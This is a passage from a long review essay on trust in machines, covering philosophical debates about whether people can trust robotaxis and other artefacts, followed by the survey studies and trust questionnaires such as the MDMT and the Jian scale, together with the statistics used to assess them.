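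The account can also explain distrust. A person who distrusts icy ground is disposed to keep questioning it. On an ordinary hiking path, she may have no settled disposition either way and will start paying attention if the path gets bumpy. Nguyen's account therefore leaves room for a neutral state between trust and distrust, which Hawley thought any theory should include.

It is less clear that the account explains betrayal. Nguyen quotes Betty Berzon, who wrote after an earthquake that being betrayed by the ground "feels like the ultimate treachery". According to Nguyen, we feel this way because we build certain things into how we act and treat them almost as parts of ourselves. When one of them fails, it is like having a hand that will not move or a memory that is starting to go. Nguyen calls this feeling alienation and describes it as a type of betrayal, or at least something close to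 it.

This view has some merit because it explains why a collapsing bookshelf is only annoying, while a sudden steering failure in a car provokes a much sharper reaction. It may even explain some reactions to people. When a university payroll office breaks its commitments, university staff can be furious, but few would say it had betrayed them, perhaps because they were never close to it.

But when philosophers treat betrayal as the sign of trust, they usually have in mind someone with grounds for complaint. Berzon took weeks to recover, but nobody had wronged her, and Nguyen accepts that objects are not open to moral criticism. Viehoff points out that, on an account like Nguyen's, Kant's neighbours trusted him if they had stopped thinking about whether he would appear. If he had then stayed in bed, they might have been badly disoriented, but they would have had no more right to complain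 than if they had been checking on him every day.

Viehoff defends such accounts by arguing that many failures of trust between people also fall short of betrayal, as when a student does not turn up to an online office hour. Both the milder and the more serious failures involve the sudden reversal of an expectation, which a violinist also experiences when a bow fails in the middle of a concert.

Surprise alone does not seem enough, however, since Nguyen does not count it as betrayal when a bookshelf collapses without warning. The closeness matters as well. Nguyen has probably explained a kind of shock that is more than disappointment but not a grievance, and that people feel only about things they had stopped thinking of as separate from themselves.

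This closeness also carries a risk, which Nguyen illustrates with Google Search. Someone who uses it without question lets it direct her attention, and Google can change how it works without her noticing. A regular robotaxi passenger may likewise have stopped thinking about the driving months ago, and an update could have changed how the car drives since then.

### What a machine is supposed to do

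Nickel argues that trusting a machine involves more than judging it likely to work. People get angry with cars that will not start and computers that will not print. This would be hard to understand if they had only made a forecast, because a failed forecast should leave a person puzzled rather than angry. They must also have felt entitled to the machine's working. On this view, to trust a machine is to be willing to rely on it for something one values, while thinking both that it is worth relying on and that it is supposed to do the job.

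Here, what a machine is "supposed to" do depends first on what the machine is for, and the phrase does not imply a moral duty. Nickel illustrates this with a coin. A gambler who has bet on heads has no reason to be angry with a coin that lands tails, because coins are not supposed to land heads. But if a vending machine rejects the same coin, he has some reason to be annoyed with the coin, because coins are meant to be used in vending machines.

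This separates two things that the argument against trusting machines puts together. A machine can fall short of a standard without being responsible for its failure. It also suits the man on the crossing rather well. The car is not serving any goal of his, but he can still think that it is supposed to stop for him. (He may not meet the other half of the definition, which requires him to be willing to rely on it.)

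Ryan could accept nearly all of this and still deny that it amounts to trust. Ryan already allows that people have expectations about how machines should function, and that disappointment is the right response when a machine does not meet them. The remaining disagreement is whether reliance together with such an expectation should be called trust.

In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel gives a reason for saying that we trust some machines but only rely on others. A bridge can be strong or weak, but a system that perceives its surroundings can also be mistaken about them. If a robotaxi mistakes a man for a signpost, we criticise it in some of the ways we would criticise a driver. Designers also give machines polite manners and human features. Nickel thinks these would not make trust genuine on their own, because they do not reflect any underlying personality. But combined with the machine's ability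 to get things right or wrong, and with the engineers who stand behind it, they support a kind of trust that may be no thinner than trust in an institution.

By 2022 Nickel had developed this into the view that we trust something when we give it discretion over a matter we value and expect it to serve its purpose. Viehoff explains that Nickel still blames the designer for a failure. This describes a robotaxi quite well, since the passenger leaves speed, braking and lane choice to the car but would complain to Waymo about a failure. Viehoff finds the view unsatisfactory as an explanation of betrayal, because a passenger who feels betrayed by the designers seems to have been trusting them all along.

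### Which concept of trust to have

If a climber stopped worrying about her rope, Ryan and Nguyen could disagree only about whether to call this trust. Examples are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because the two would describe them differently. Viehoff therefore asks which concept of trust would be most useful, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering.

Viehoff proposes four tests for a useful concept of trust. It should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people act and cooperate as they do, account for how they feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. Viehoff applies these tests to accounts that limit trust to beings with minds like ours, and to accounts like Nguyen's that do not.

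Both kinds of account can distinguish trust from reliance in a way that matters in practice. The distinction shows whom we can motivate by counting on them if trust requires a mind, or where we have stopped being vigilant if it requires only that we stop questioning. The accounts that require a mind are probably better at explaining cooperation, since people often do what others expect because others expect it. The broader accounts explain how we manage to do more by handing tasks over to tools. On feelings, Viehoff relies on the argument that sudden reversal is enough, which I have suggested is the weakest part of the comparison. Hawley can define distrust as declining to rely on a commitment, and Nguyen can define it as a disposition to keep questioning.

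Viehoff finds no concept of trust clearly better, provided that everyone knows which one they are using. But in practice, people might say they trust a machine in Nguyen's sense while half assuming that it means well, and this confusion worries Ryan. Viehoff answers that we can remove it either by stopping people from using the word "trust" for machines or by changing what they understand by it.

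Viehoff also defends the broader concept of trust with a point its critics had mostly overlooked. If a machine is not the kind of thing one can trust, one cannot *distrust* it either, and a worried person can only decline to rely on it. That is a poor option for someone whose city is full of robotaxis. Viehoff thinks people need to be able to express anger and suspicion towards technology that large companies impose on them, and that hearing this distrust may lead designers to do better.

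I doubt this is decisive. A pedestrian who says "I don't trust Waymo" has directed her suspicion at a company that can respond. But she may have no view about the company and just think the cars are dangerous, and it would be strange to tell her that she is making a conceptual error. Viehoff acknowledges that the effects of adopting either concept are partly an empirical matter and hard to predict, and leans towards a moderate view like Nickel's.

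Another proposal is to have two concepts, one for trust between people and one for trust in AI. Under both, the trusted party has to be more than reliable, and trust offers some assurance to a person who is vulnerable and cannot be certain of the outcome. Besides reliability, trust between people might require goodwill or a commitment, while trust in AI would require features such as fairness, transparency, respect for human autonomy and human oversight, which the European guidelines already require.

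The case for this proposal comes largely from medicine. An algorithm that detects skin cancer can do as well as doctors in testing and still perform worse on dark skin, if it was developed with too few images of dark-skinned patients. Its accuracy in the test would be real, but it wouldn't show how well the algorithm works for those patients, to whom that matters a great deal. The proposal also limits the new concept to AI, on the grounds that AI acts more independently than a lift or a thermostat, is harder to understand, and increasingly makes serious decisions about people's lives.

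This avoids the charge of nonsense, because nobody is claiming that the machine has goodwill. But it is more about what a machine should be like than about the person who trusts it. A passenger could know that a robotaxi was fair, transparent and well supervised and still be too nervous to get in. One could also ask why "reliable and ethically designed" would not do just as well as "trustworthy". Defenders of "trustworthy" answer that the other words leave out the risk and vulnerability that people associate with trust, and may encourage companies to treat ethics as a purely technical problem.

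### Trust as saved effort

The philosophers Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò propose the simpler idea that trusting a machine means relying on it without checking. On their 2020 definition, as Viehoff reports it, a person has "simple trust" in a system if she is willing to rely on it for some goal and plans to do so without deliberately seeking or processing more information about whether it can achieve that goal. For example, a doctor who begins by comparing a diagnostic program's results with her own comes to trust the program when she stops comparing them.

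This idea has a precedent in Mariarosaria Taddeo's notion of "e-trust", which applies to interactions between artificial agents. *Contextual Trust* (2023) explains that e-trust minimises the effort the trusting party needs to reach its goal. The idea is also useful outside technology. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as reduced monitoring to study how it evolves in social dilemmas, where each party might do better by letting the others down.

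A more recent version of the proposal defines trust as a quantitative property of reliance. The fewer resources a person invests while using a system, the more they trust it. The definition is meant to serve a practical goal, which is for people to rely on AI to an appropriate degree, for objective reasons, and without wasting effort. It relates directly to the last of these. If two doctors rely on the same program equally often, and one spends ten minutes a day checking it while the other spends one, the second trusts it more. But if the program makes frequent mistakes, she should spend more time checking it.

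*Data over dialogue* (2025) objects that Ferrario, Loi and Viganò don't justify using monitoring to distinguish trust from reliance. It argues that the difference lies in the stance we take towards the other party, which is roughly Holton's view. A defender of the effort account could reply that effort can be measured, while a stance can't be, or not easily, but effort may still be the wrong thing to measure.

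A robotaxi passenger has no practical way to check the software, and may not be able to do much if she sees something wrong. She might sit still with her eyes shut because she is asleep or because she is terrified. If trust is measured by how little time and information she uses on checking, she counts as trusting the car completely in both cases. Viehoff notes that people who distrust something they cannot monitor are often anxious, and a count of their checks would not include that anxiety. A defender of this account could count worry as one of the resources she uses, which would give a more sensible answer, but it would also bring the account much closer to Nguyen's and make trust much harder to measure.

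### What these views predict about a passenger

Most of these philosophers are arguing about which attitudes make sense, and people can have attitudes that do not. But if we assume that a robotaxi passenger's reactions roughly follow one of these accounts, each account predicts different reactions.

If Ryan is right, a passenger stranded by a robotaxi on the way to hospital may feel that the car has betrayed her, but that feeling should fade when she thinks about what the car is. If a human driver had abandoned her, she would still be angry after the same reflection, and might well be angrier.

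If a rider's trust in a driverless car is really trust in the people behind it, news about those people should affect it. If Waymo sold its fleet to a company she considers dishonest, with a guarantee that the software, maintenance and remote helpers would stay the same, her trust should fall on the day of the sale, even though she expects the cars to drive exactly as before.

Nguyen's account predicts that a robotaxi passenger can lose her trust while her beliefs and habits stay the same. After one violent, unexplained stop, she may still consider robotaxis just as safe and take them just as often, but watch the road all the way to work.

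Nickel thinks it matters what the car was supposed to do. A passenger might be delayed ten minutes by a fallen tree, or because the car drove straight past her hotel. Even if both surprised her equally, she should be indignant with the car only in the second case.

The proposal for a separate concept of trust in AI implies that she should care about other people's safety as well as her own. If she learns that the cars are slower to recognise wheelchair users, she should trust them less, even if she has never used a wheelchair and her own rides are as safe as ever.

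The effort account leads to the oddest prediction. If Waymo gave a passenger a screen showing everything the car had detected, she might find it so reassuring that she watched it for the whole ride. She would be calmer and more confident than before, but she would also be putting more effort into checking, so by this account she would trust the car less than she did without the screen.

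## What non-experts mean when they say they trust a machine

Few passengers have any of these accounts in mind. A woman who says she trusts a robotaxi after riding in it may mean that she trusts the software or Waymo, or only that she expects to arrive safely next time too. Philosophers can argue about which of these deserves to be called trust, but what people mean by the word is an empirical question that psychologists have started to study.

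### Whether "I trust the AI" sounds natural

In a 2026 preprint, *Trust in AI is not a conceptual confusion*, Ethan Landes, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett asked people whether the sentence "I trust the AI" makes sense. According to a review by Everett and colleagues, which shares two authors with the preprint, participants found the sentence sensible and natural, but not the same sentence about the moon or the number five. Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that people think AI can have good intentions and be trusted, as other social agents can. The review gives no ratings or sample size, so it does not show how big the difference was or how many participants disagreed.

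The result is evidence against the claim that trusting an artefact is as obvious a mistake as asking what colour a number is. Participants seem to have found it odd to trust a number, but they did not react the same way to AI.

It is weaker evidence that people see AI as a social agent. Hardly anyone could name something they depend on the moon for, and nobody is vulnerable to the number five, so sentences about trusting them may sound odd only because nothing is at stake. A better comparison would be something people depend on that plainly has no intentions, such as a rope or a lift. If people find "I trust this rope" as natural as "I trust the AI", accepting the sentence about AI does not show that they think AI has intentions.

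Philosophers disagree about how people use the word "trust" for things that aren't human. Nguyen writes of climbers trusting their ropes, whereas Alberto Giubilini thinks that we would not say we trust a bus, and that when we speak of trusting cars and pets, we are treating them as human. An inexpensive survey could test both claims.

Another approach is to let people define trust themselves. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), which reports a survey of Africans, asked respondents to describe briefly what trust meant to them, without mentioning AI in the question. In 99 answers, respondents wrote about trusting some kind of entity. Some included machines, with phrases such as "whomever or whatever" and "human or machine", but 29 wrote only about people. One respondent wrote that trusting a person means believing that they are good and honest and will do no harm, while trusting a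 thing means believing that it is "safe and reliable". Another described trust as accepting advice from a person or system "without superfluous questioning", which is close to Nguyen's account.

These answers may overstate how readily people think of machines. The rest of the questionnaire was about AI, and many respondents used terms from AI ethics, including some that appeared elsewhere in the questionnaire. Even so, they disagreed on whether trust extends beyond people.

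### From ordinary usage to official language

Suppose most people find it natural to say they trust AI. One argument, inspired by Wittgenstein, is that a word's meaning is usually its use, so trust is the broad thing people use the word for. *Data over dialogue* replies that people often say they are jealous of a friend's new car when they are actually envious, which confuses two concepts that stay distinct however often people do it. This reply works well for jealousy and envy because we can say independently how they differ, but it is less convincing for trust because philosophers have not agreed on what separates trust from reliance.

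The philosopher Ophelia Deroy objects to defending official phrases such as "trustworthy AI" on the grounds that they match how the public already thinks. She argues that folk beliefs about AI may be inconsistent, and that they cannot settle what officials should say. Someone might complain that a chatbot lied to her and, an hour later, tell her son that it is only a program, so it isn't clear which of these beliefs an official phrase should match.

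The finding about the moon does not answer Deroy, because a sentence can sound natural to people whose beliefs about it conflict. Most of us also find it natural to say that the sun has gone down, but that is no reason for astronomy textbooks to say that the sun moves around the Earth. Usage still matters to officials because they need to know how the public will understand them. Everett and colleagues cite linguistic research suggesting that people who meet a familiar word in an unusual use tend to carry over parts of its main meaning. If so, an official who calls a robotaxi trustworthy may lead some listeners to think that it has good intentions.

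### Sorting the words for trust

People who say they trust a machine may be crediting it with quite different qualities. The distinction between performance trust and moral trust is meant to separate these qualities, and it owes a lot to the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023), they explain how they developed the measure by asking people about words.

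Malle and Ullman started with 62 words and phrases from a thesaurus and the research literature, including "skilled", "reliable" and "honest". Participants placed each one on a scale from "capacity trust", which is trust that an agent can complete a task, to "personal trust", which is trust that it will not put you at risk. The researchers then used principal components analysis, which finds groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together. They expected two groups but found four, which they named Capable, Reliable, Ethical and Sincere.

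Next, they asked people to sort 32 trust-related words and five unrelated ones into five bins, four named after these dimensions and one for anything else. For the top words in each bin, between 51% and 88% of participants agreed on the placement. If people had sorted at random, about 20% would have put a given word in any one bin.

*MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) turned these results into a 16-item questionnaire, with four items for each dimension. For example, "can count on" is a Reliable item, "skilled" is Capable, "has integrity" is Ethical and "authentic" is Sincere. The Reliable and Capable items measure performance trust, which the questionnaire calls capacity trust, and the Ethical and Sincere items measure moral trust. People can rate how well each item describes the robot or answer "Does Not Fit".

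In a later study for his doctorate, Ullman gave 92 participants more freedom by letting them sort 41 words into two to six groups of their own and then name the groups. Almost three-quarters made at least four groups. The most common names were "moral" (30 people), "competent" (29), "honest" (28), "dependable" (23) and "caring" (21). Malle and Ullman took "caring" as a sign of a fifth dimension, benevolence, and added it to a 20-item version of the questionnaire.

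Participants did not have to judge a machine in any of these sorting tasks, and in the 32-word task the bins stood for types of person. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people think about trustworthiness in general than of how they judge robots. When people use the questionnaire to rate a particular robot or human, the dimensions are harder to tell apart. Malle and Ullman report that scores on different dimensions often correlate above 0.5 and analyses typically find only two factors.

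An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle divided 798 people among 32 conditions, with about 25 in each. Each condition combined one of four scenarios with one of the four dimensions, and the robot's behaviour on that dimension became better or worse. Scores on each dimension responded to the change, but the scores overall fitted two dimensions best, reliable-capable and ethical-sincere. The broad division between performance and morality therefore has more support than the finer divisions, although Ullman's doctoral work found that information about kindness changed benevolence scores more than any others.

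Critics are less sure that the questionnaire works outside such studies. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) points out that Malle and Ullman developed it through online word tasks and tested it on written descriptions of robots, so it may not be reliable when people interact with a robot. HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), an expert assessment, finds no test of the questionnaire's validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to) in the chapter that introduced it. Everett and colleagues credit the same chapter with two such tests, one using the sorting task and the other an experiment, so the disagreement seems to be about what counts as a test.

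*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) did use the questionnaire with a robot in the room, a 32-centimetre humanoid that a human operator controlled. After the robot violated participants' trust, their moral trust was significantly lower than at the start (p = 0.003), while their performance trust had not changed significantly (p = 0.07). But technical problems forced the researchers to discard 10 of their 24 participants. With only 14 people left, the lack of a significant change is poor evidence that performance trust held steady.

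### Calling a robot sincere

Someone can rate a robot as sincere even though it is incapable of sincerity, because the rating measures perceived trustworthiness, or how trustworthy the robot seems to that person. For Everett and colleagues, moral trust likewise depends on whether people treat a machine as a moral agent and judge whether it might do harm.

The rating also does not show what the person had in mind. Suppose a home robot breaks a glass, reports the accident and apologises, and its owner gives it a high score for sincerity. She may believe that it regrets what it did, mean only that it reports its mistakes accurately, or be thinking of the remote operator who was partly controlling it.

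The "Does Not Fit" option, which lets people opt out of an item, helps a little. Malle and Ullman report that people choose it more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items, so people do not apply moral words to every machine. Malle and Ullman also cite *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that the option makes trust ratings easier to interpret. They suggest that researchers may not need the moral items for self-driving cars.

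### Maps, drones and self-driving cars

Claessens and Everett compared 20 AI systems in another 2026 preprint. According to the review by Everett and colleagues, people's overall trust rose with both performance and morality. Performance was the stronger indicator of trust for systems such as Google Maps' AI, and morality was stronger for systems such as autonomous killer drones. This is plausible, since wrong directions are simply a performance failure, whereas a drone that kills effectively may be more frightening for that reason. The review gives no sample size or coefficients for this study either.

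Myers and Everett (2026), from the same group, similarly found that people see an AI system as more trustworthy when it is more moral and when it performs better. It would be useful for other researchers to repeat these studies, because the group has its own view of what trust in AI is. University of Kent's *Trust in Moral Machines*, the web page of Everett's project, describes it as "at its core, a moral phenomenon".

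A meta-analysis that Everett and colleagues discuss gives some support to Malle and Ullman's suggestion about cars. Performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI in the analysis, but it mattered relatively more for automated vehicles and general algorithms than for chatbots and social robots.

Four online studies at Ohio State University in 2019 and 2020, with 3,937 American participants, suggest that morality still matters for self-driving cars. In a survey of 455 people, those who agreed more strongly that they would trust a self-driving car were more supportive of policies allowing them. But trust explained only a further 3% of the variation in support after the researchers accounted for perceived risks and benefits, general feelings about the cars, and people's backgrounds.

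Two larger surveys, one about self-driving cars and one about aeroplanes, distinguished competence from integrity, and the vehicle from its manufacturer. The researchers measured a car's integrity by asking whether people would trust it "to do the right thing" and "to have good intentions". The table shows how much people's stated intention to travel, on a seven-point scale, rose with each extra point they gave a quality, holding their other ratings and backgrounds constant.

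| Quality rated | Self-driving cars (1,691 people) | Aeroplanes (853 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence of the vehicle | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Integrity of the vehicle | 0.31 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Competence of the manufacturer | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Integrity of the manufacturer | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |

Among people who thought a self-driving car equally competent, those who credited it with more integrity were more eager to ride in it. The researchers suggest that aeroplanes differ because they are familiar and have a human pilot. But the result for cars is hard to interpret because of how the questions were worded. For a car, doing the right thing mostly means braking and steering correctly, so a question about doing the right thing may partly measure competence. The question about good intentions is more clearly about morality.

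The figure for the manufacturer's integrity is some evidence against the view that people who trust a car really trust its makers. It is not decisive, because people's opinions of a car and its manufacturer presumably overlap, and a regression cannot cleanly divide their shared effect between them.

The fourth study was an experiment with 938 people. Each read a message that described either a self-driving car or its manufacturer as having high or low competence and high or low integrity. High integrity meant caring about passengers' safety, being open and serving the public interest. Intention to use such cars averaged 4.76 out of 7 among people who read a high-integrity message, compared with 4.34 among those who read a low-integrity one. Support for the policies averaged 4.02 out of 6, compared with 3.77. Whether the message described the car or the manufacturer made no significant difference.

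These effects are small, explaining 1% to 2% of the variation between people, and the participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. The experiment also cannot show that anyone believes a car has motives. Someone who thinks no car can care about anything could still be put off by reading that a car does not care about passengers' safety, because she would take it as a criticism of the design.

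### Social habits and figures of speech

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and other researchers at Stanford argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then evaluated it. They rated it more highly when they answered on that computer than on a different one, much as people are kinder about someone's work to their face. Yet participants denied that they would be polite to a computer. Everett and colleagues cite findings that people perceive personalities in computers, and that in virtual reality they adjust their moral judgements to agree with a group of AI avatars, as they do with a group of humans.

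Nass thought that people treated computers as social agents mindlessly, out of habit, without believing that the computers had feelings. If that is right, someone may treat a robotaxi the same way without thinking that it is a social agent.

Alternatively, people may use social words for machines as a convenient shorthand. A driver can say that her car hates cold mornings without believing that it has emotions. Similarly, someone who says he trusts a robotaxi to have good intentions may mean that its designers have set it up to protect him.

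If social words are only a convenience, describing a product in human terms should do little to change how much people trust it. Inie and Druga (2024) tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* with 954 people, who read either human-like or plainly technical descriptions of fictitious AI systems. Overall, the human-like descriptions made people no more likely to trust the systems. This result fits the convenience reading but does not rule out Nass's view, since people might respond socially to a machine however it is described.

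Follow-up questions would be a better test. If someone says a robotaxi is sincere, researchers could ask whether it could lie, and whether it would deserve blame if it did. A person who was speaking loosely should reject both ideas, just as the driver would deny that anyone could talk her car out of hating the cold. Researchers could also offer a more literal alternative, such as "the company designed this car to protect me". If most people preferred that to "this car means well", they were probably using the moral words as shorthand.

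These questions would show what people believe, but Nass's claim is about how they behave. To test that, researchers could give people rides in two robotaxis with the same owner, safety record and driving style. After braking hard, one would apologise and the other would display a short technical message with the same information. If passengers then chose the apologetic car more often, convenient wording could not easily explain it, because they would be choosing a car, not describing one. Any who still laughed at the idea that a car can be sorry would be behaving much as Nass's participants did.

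## What trust questionnaires measure

Researchers can rarely offer people a choice between two robotaxis, so they usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it this way. People rate statements, called items, such as "I can trust the system", often from 1 to 7, and the researchers average the ratings. A set of items meant to produce one score is called a scale.

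Many researchers ask a single question about trust, which is quicker than asking several, but the answers are not comparable when people mean different things by "trust". With several items, an unusual interpretation of one item has less effect on the score. Researchers then have to show that the items measure the same thing.

### How researchers build and check a scale

Researchers developing a trust questionnaire usually start with more items than they need, drawn from theory, earlier questionnaires or interviews. They give these items to many people and see which answers rise and fall together. If passengers who call a robotaxi reliable also tend to call it dependable, both answers may reflect the same underlying opinion. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such shared influences, called factors, and estimating how closely each item is related to each factor. Researchers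 use exploratory factor analysis to estimate the number of factors from the correlations between answers, and confirmatory factor analysis to test how well factors they specified in advance account for the answers.

Researchers also check internal consistency, which is how far the items agree with one another. They usually report Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

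Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of people's answers to item $i$, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If each person gives the same answer to every item, but people differ from each other, alpha is 1. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) recommends an alpha of at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one, and warns that an alpha above about 0.95 suggests redundant items.

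A scale can have a high alpha even if it measures more than one thing. Suppose five items all correlate at 0.7 with one another, seven others do the same, and the two sets are uncorrelated. If all the items have the same variance, alpha for the 12 items together is still 0.85. Razin and Feigh point out that alpha assumes a single factor and that it also rises as researchers add items.

A high alpha also doesn't show that the scale measures trust. Ten questions about the comfort of a robotaxi's seats could easily have an alpha of 0.9. A scale is valid if it measures what it is supposed to, and researchers look for several kinds of evidence of this. Scores should be related to things that theory connects with trust, such as a general tendency to trust machines, but not so closely that the two are indistinguishable. They should also fall when a machine performs badly and, ideally, help predict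 what people do.

To compare groups, researchers need measurement invariance, meaning that the items work the same way in each group. For example, an engineer may take "The system has integrity" to mean that the system is technically sound, while a passenger may take it to mean that the system is honest. The two could trust a robotaxi equally and still give different answers. To test for invariance, researchers check whether each item is tied to the factor equally strongly in both groups, and whether people with the same level of trust tend to give the same answer regardless of group. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, which tested a scale for language models on 752 British users, found invariance between men and women. This supports comparing men with women, but it doesn't show that the scale works equally well for passengers and pedestrians, or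 in English and Japanese.

### The Jian scale

The most widely used scale of trust in machines began as a project for the US Air Force. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, objected that earlier questionnaires had depended on their designers' theories of trust. They wanted to base one on how people understand the relevant words. (Most researchers cite the journal version, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000.)

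First, seven graduate students in linguistics or English judged whether each of 138 words was related to trust, and described trust and distrust in their own words. The researchers added words from these descriptions and removed irrelevant or ambiguous ones, which left 96 by their count. Next, 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some rated the words for trust between people, some for trust in automated systems, and some for trust in general. The researchers kept 30 words, half positive and half negative. Finally, another 30 students, ten for each kind of trust, rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs, such as "love" and "sneaky".

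The researchers had tried factor analysis on the earlier ratings but found the factors hard to interpret, so they used cluster analysis instead. This groups words that people judge to be similar, and the researchers wrote one item for each of 12 groups. Some items were considerably different in meaning from the words they represented. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a group of words that includes honesty, friendship and love.

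The finished scale has twelve items, each rated from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five measure distrust. People rate how far the system is deceptive, behaves in an underhanded way and will cause harm, and how far they are suspicious and wary of it. The other seven measure trust. People rate how far the system provides security, has integrity, and is dependable and reliable, and how far they are confident in it, can trust it and are familiar with it.

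Nobody rated an actual machine at any stage. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* says that the researchers tested only words, did not explain how they turned them into statements, and may never have tested the statements. It also says that the groups behind the items seem to match those for trust between people. This may just be because two figure captions were swapped in the 1998 report, since its written description of the groups for machines fits the items. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and said it still needed validation.

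They did not give a scoring rule either. But they had concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, so many researchers reverse the distrust items by subtracting each rating from 8, then average all 12 items. Suppose a tired passenger ticks 6 on everything. Her seven trust items add up to 42 points, and her five distrust items become 2s and add 10. Her score is 52/12, or 4.33, close to the midpoint of 4.

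Reversing the distrust items keeps a habit of agreeing with everything from looking like high trust. But another passenger could tick 4 on every trust item, 3 on four of the distrust items and 4 on the fifth, and she would also score 4.33. Her opinions are moderate, while the first passenger has said that the car is both very reliable and very deceptive. A third person who has never thought about robotaxis might tick "not at all" throughout and score 3.5, as if she mildly distrusted them.

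### Whether trust and distrust need separate scores

For automated systems, Jian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between a word's average rating for trust and its average rating for distrust. Because this correlation is across words rather than people, it is weaker evidence for a single score than it appears. It shows that people consider a word they associate with trust, such as "loyalty", contrary to distrust, but it does not show that someone who becomes more wary of a particular robotaxi will trust it less by the same amount.

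Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale by showing 1,485 Americans two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In each pair, one system behaved well and the other badly. People who saw the car drive safely through a city gave it an average of 4.10 on the trust items and 2.90 on the distrust items. Those who saw it approach a pedestrian crossing, apparently without slowing for someone trying to cross, gave it 2.06 for trust and 4.95 for distrust.

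A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a model with one factor. On a common index of misfit, for which researchers usually want a value below 0.06, the one-factor model scored 0.157 and the two-factor model 0.103. The two-factor model therefore missed that standard, though it met the standards for two other indices. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate averages for trust and distrust, and never reversing the distrust items to make one total.

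*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also found two factors but defended a single score, partly because the 12 items had an alpha of at least 0.94. This is weak support for a single score, since two quite separate sets of items can also produce a high alpha. A better reason for caution about the two factors is that all the items in one are favourable to the system and all the items in the other are unfavourable. The division could therefore arise just because some people tend to agree with statements or read them carelessly. Both studies acknowledge this possibility.

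The items also differ in content. Most of the distrust items are about deceit and harm, while most of the trust items are about confidence and reliable performance, so some of the division may be between moral trust and performance trust. Researchers could test this by adding unfavourable items about performance, such as "The system often makes mistakes", and favourable items about honesty. If the answers still divided into favourable and unfavourable, the difference in content would not explain the division.

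Until someone settles this, two averages seem safer because they preserve more information. They can also represent the neutral space that philosophers describe between trust and distrust, since a person with no opinion of delivery robots can score low on both.

There is better evidence that the scale responds to what it should. In two of the experiments in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, each with 270 Americans, people read about one of three AI systems, including a self-driving car. The system was described as performing well or badly in the first experiment, and as having high or low integrity in the second. In both, trust in the car was about 1.6 standard deviations higher when the description was favorable, a very large difference. Scores were generally related to people's tendency to trust machines, but mostly unrelated to their tendency to trust other people.

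The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. But people reported their trust and their intentions in the same sitting, and they had only read about the system. Someone who has just ticked "I can trust the system" may say they would use it to appear consistent.

### Bias and altered versions

The scale may also make people look more trusting than they are. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found evidence that it is skewed towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used the scale without changing it. If two groups of passengers ride in different cars and fill in the scale, the bias may raise both averages by a similar amount, so the difference between them could still be informative. But an average slightly above the midpoint would be poor evidence that passengers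 trust a car on balance.

Many other researchers alter the scale. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI use modified questionnaires, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how researchers use and change the Jian scale, warns that altering parts of a validated measure can easily undermine it. Evidence about the original 12 items does not automatically apply to a different set.

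*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, September 2026) used four items adapted from the scale. It studied whether AI models could predict which actions a particular person would want a robot to take, and each person's profile included trust as a trait. People rated whether "the robot system" is reliable, whether they can trust it, whether they have confidence in it, and whether it is trustworthy and follows appropriate norms. The researchers averaged the four answers.

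The modified questionnaire omits all five distrust items, so someone who ticks 6 on everything now scores 6 instead of 4.33. The item about norms combines two questions, and a person who thinks a robot is trustworthy but rude has no good way to answer it. People also answered in Chinese and on a scale of agreement. They were asked about robots in general, so the score is closer to a propensity to trust robots than to trust in any one of them. The researchers recruited 20 people and kept the ten whose questionnaire answers differed most. That suits a study of individual differences, but their trust scores don't measure how much the public trusts robots.

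*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* had already tested a short version in two further experiments. The short version keeps three of the original items: being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. Zhang and colleagues' other three items are nearly the same. The short version is convenient for asking people repeatedly during a ride, but its alpha of 0.97 is above the level at which Razin and Feigh suspect redundancy. It has no item about integrity, although scores still fell when people read about a system with less integrity.

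### The Körber and Schaefer scales

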